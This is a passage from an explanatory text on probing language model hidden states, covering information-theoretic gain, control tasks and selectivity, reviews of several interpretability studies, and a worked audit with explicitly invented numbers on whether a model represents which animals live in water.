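As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues compare the model's vector with a simpler function of the same input, $c(R)$, such as a static word vector. The gain is

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

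In English, parts of speech had an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. Static fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In others the estimated gain was negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data.

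The comparison with static vectors works well for names, but mutual information does not. The full name "tiger shark" already determines whether the animal lives in water, so the true information gain over the name's tokens is zero for every model and layer. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sentences, and say that perfect probes would teach us about language rather than the representations.

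They acknowledge that a model might instead make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define this better. For a linear probe, one can restrict the bound to the family of linear probes:

$$I_{\text{lin}}(T;R) = H(T) - \min_{q \ \text{linear}} H_q(T \mid R)$$

The amount of information that a linear probe can extract may rise from one layer to the next, even when the mutual information for the whole name stays the same. The objection to simple probes doesn't apply to researchers who measure this amount, because the restriction to linear probes is part of the claim they want to test. It still applies to anyone who concludes from a failed linear probe that the information is absent.

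*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe, which suggests that the disagreement over controls is smaller than it looks.

However, the control score, and therefore selectivity, depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model through a prompt, gave each distinct word a random part of speech. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on this control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe has to recognise words to learn random labels for them, and the model's vectors help it do so.

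### Word identity and inflection in modern models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* applies control tasks to 25 models in six languages. Its probes predict either a word's identity, such as "walk" for "walked", or its inflection, such as past tense. The control gives each distinct word form a random label. The results below are for linear probes on English in Llama-3-8B.

| Depth | Inflection: accuracy | Inflection: selectivity | Identity: accuracy | Identity: selectivity |
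|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91.2% | 4.1 | 86.4% | −0.3 |
| One quarter | 97.1% | 51.6 | 79.4% | 13.2 |
| Half | 97.4% | 48.2 | 79.6% | 14.6 |
| Three quarters | 97.6% | 47.4 | 81.6% | 14.0 |
| End | 96.2% | 49.7 | 74.9% | 11.7 |

Inflection remained easy to read at every depth in nearly all the models, while word identity generally became harder to read in deeper layers. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on word identity fell from 98.0 to 77.2 per cent.

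Most of the jump in selectivity for inflection in the first quarter of Llama-3-8B comes from word forms becoming harder to recognise, as in ELMo, so the jump is weak evidence about inflection itself. Accuracy on the control task fell from 87.1 to 45.5 per cent, while accuracy on the real task rose by only 6 points.

The paper describes selectivity for word identity as close to zero, and takes this as a sign that surface correlations explain the high accuracy. But in English, selectivity is between 10 and 18 points in most models after the first layer. The control is also too similar to the real task, because both require the probe to associate each word form with a label. The main difference is that "walk" and "walked" share a label in the real task.

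If this explains the low selectivity, selectivity should be lowest in languages where words have few forms, and the published scores show this pattern. At the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, selectivity for word identity was −0.1 points in Chinese, which has very little inflection, 12.1 in English, and 21.8 in Russian, which has a lot. A probe for word identity has to recognise words, so a control that penalises word recognition is a poor test of such a probe.

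Nonlinear probes were usually less selective than linear ones. For inflection at the middle of Llama-3-8B, the nonlinear probe was 0.3 points more accurate but 6.8 points less selective. For Turkish, however, nonlinear probes were more selective in several models.

All these results rely on the last piece of a split word, which the paper acknowledges may not be the best choice for every model. The paper also tested how splitting affects analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and found that whole-word embeddings worked much better than sums or averages of the pieces' embeddings. But this test used embeddings from before the first layer, so it doesn't show whether the last piece represents the whole word in later layers.

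The paper also reports an attempt to change a word's inflection by adding a vector to its hidden state. In most models, this changed the linear probe's prediction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, because moving the hidden state far enough along a direction the probe reads will change the prediction. The test didn't measure the model's output, so it can't show whether the model uses the same direction.

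### Features for known and unknown entities

Frequency is a serious confound because a probe may detect an entity's familiarity directly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity at the last token of a name in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

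They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the entities in between. For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, and also the reverse.

The best features worked for all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, their scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan", and another was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

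Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the chat version of the model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it refused without the intervention. For comparison, they strengthened ten randomly chosen features by the same amount. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, although the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

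It is less clear whether the features track knowledge or something correlated with it. The main comparison did not match known and unknown names for frequency or number of tokens, and "Joordan" is rarer than "Jordan" and probably splits into more tokens. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were more active on these. This makes unusual spelling a less likely explanation, but new titles are also rare in the training data.

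A property probe could use a feature that tracks how familiar an entity is. If the sea animals in a dataset are mostly famous and the land animals mostly obscure, a direction for familiarity would predict which animals live in water.

### Lexical cues in relation probes

A revealing word can also come from the sentence around a name. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to identify the relation between two entities, such as a bridge crossing a river. The probes read the position just before the model writes the second entity.

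The best probes used the separate contributions of individual attention heads. With five relations and five training examples of each, they reached about 90 to 91 per cent accuracy. They scored about 65 per cent when limited to what attention brought from the last token of the first entity, so much of the useful signal came from elsewhere in the text.

Popovič and Färber then made the task harder by using 16 relations. Because these probes are linear, one can divide each prediction into contributions from individual tokens. In a sentence about a bridge, "crosses" contributed strongly, but so did "bridge", which merely tends to occur with the relation. They compared each token's contribution with how typical the token was of the predicted relation in the training examples.

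The correlation was low, between 0.095 and 0.115, and only 5.3 to 7.7 per cent of the wrong predictions closely followed the typical words. Popovič and Färber conclude that lexical cues may contribute but are not the main factor.

The error figure is weak support for this because it covers only wrong predictions. If "bridge" usually occurs with the relation "crosses", a probe that relies on the word will usually be right, so most uses of the shortcut would produce correct predictions. Nearly half of the positive evidence for the predicted relations also came from typical words. A stronger test would remove or replace those words and measure how far accuracy falls.

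### An audit of "lives in water"

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model represents which animals live in water. She has 2,000 animal names of two or more tokens and splits them into 1,200 for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing. Half the animals in each set live in water.

She begins with a token-only baseline, which uses the embeddings from before the first layer. She then divides the names again so that each final token appears in only one set, and retrains all the probes. She also takes pairs of names from the new test set that have the same final token but different answers, such as "sea lion" and "mountain lion".

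| What the probe reads | Random split | No shared final tokens | Same-ending pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token | 84% | 61% | 50% |
| Mean embedding of all tokens | 88% | 69% | 64% |
| Last-token hidden state, layer 14 | 91% | 82% | 76% |

On the random split, the hidden state beats the mean embedding by only 3 points, so most of the 91 per cent could come from familiar words. When the training and test sets share no final tokens, the lead grows to 13 points. The baselines stay above chance because the embedding of "dolphin" resembles that of "whale", and because first words such as "sea" still occur in both sets. On the pairs, a probe that uses only the embedding of "lion" predicts the same label for both animals, so it gets exactly one right.

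The model's layers therefore make the property easier to read than it is from the tokens alone. With 400 test names, each score in the middle column has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, which is small compared with the lead.

The researcher next groups the 400 test names by length and frequency. She chose the names so that half the animals in each group live in water. A probe that detected only length or frequency would therefore score 50 per cent in every group.

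| Frequency | Tokens in the name | Test names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Two | 140 | 90% |
| Common | Three or more | 60 | 88% |
| Rare | Two | 60 | 77% |
| Rare | Three or more | 140 | 74% |

Overall, two-token names score 86 per cent and longer names 78 per cent, but this gap may be due to frequency rather than splitting, since most of the longer names are also rare. Among names of similar frequency, the gap is only 2 or 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few names.

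She chose layer 14 because it did best on the validation names. Layer 17 happened to do best on the test names, at 85 per cent. Reporting that score would have added 3 points just from choosing the layer on the test names.

The last step is an intervention. She asks the model whether each animal lives in water or on land, and keeps 200 test animals for which it answers correctly. If $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and $s = w \cdot h + b$ is its score for the hidden state $h$, she replaces $h$ with

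$$h' = h + (s^* - s)\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $s^*$ is the average score of animals with the opposite answer. The new vector has a score of exactly $s^*$, and changes only along the probe's direction. She makes the change at the last token of the name in layer 14, before the rest of the question, and records the model's answer.

Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction switches the model to the opposite answer for 31 per cent of the 200 animals. A change of the same size in a random direction switches 3 per cent, and replacing the whole hidden state with that of an animal from the opposite group switches 74 per cent. The change along the probe's direction alters few answers to an unrelated question about the number of legs.

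These results support the claim that the property is both readable from the hidden state and used by the model. The direction affects some of the model's answers about habitat, but the hidden state must also carry relevant information in other directions. If the intervention had changed no answers, the property would still have been readable at layer 14, and the model might have used a different direction, layer or token.

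### Inferring from failure and success

A failed probe is evidence only about the vectors it was given. It may have failed because the token, layer or pooling rule was poorly chosen, because the training set had too few names, or because the model represents the property nonlinearly.

Researchers can learn more from a failed probe by checking that the same procedure works on a property known to be readable from the same vectors. They can also question the model about the property directly. If it answers correctly, it must get the information from somewhere, so the failure mainly shows that they looked in the wrong place or used the wrong probe. Wrong answers make it more plausible that the model doesn't represent the property, though it may still contain information that it fails to use.

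A successful probe shows that the property is linearly readable in the population the test names came from. The audit's score of 82 per cent applies to English animal names with new endings. It may not hold for single-token names, other languages, or names in the middle of a long text. The score alone also does not show that the model uses the property.

Simple last-token probes remain a reasonable choice for showing only that a property is readable at the last token of certain names in a certain layer. The last token has access to the whole name and gives one vector whatever the name's length. Fixing the position in advance also leaves fewer chances to pick a result that is high only by chance. Supporting this limited claim doesn't require researchers to compare pooling rules or intervene on the model, but they still need held-out names and a fair choice of layer.

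A probe that relies on a shared word such as "shark" is still useful for detecting mentions of sea animals with little compute, as long as the names it is used on have similar endings. But the token-only baseline is essential when someone claims that the model has combined the tokens or retrieved a fact about the animal.
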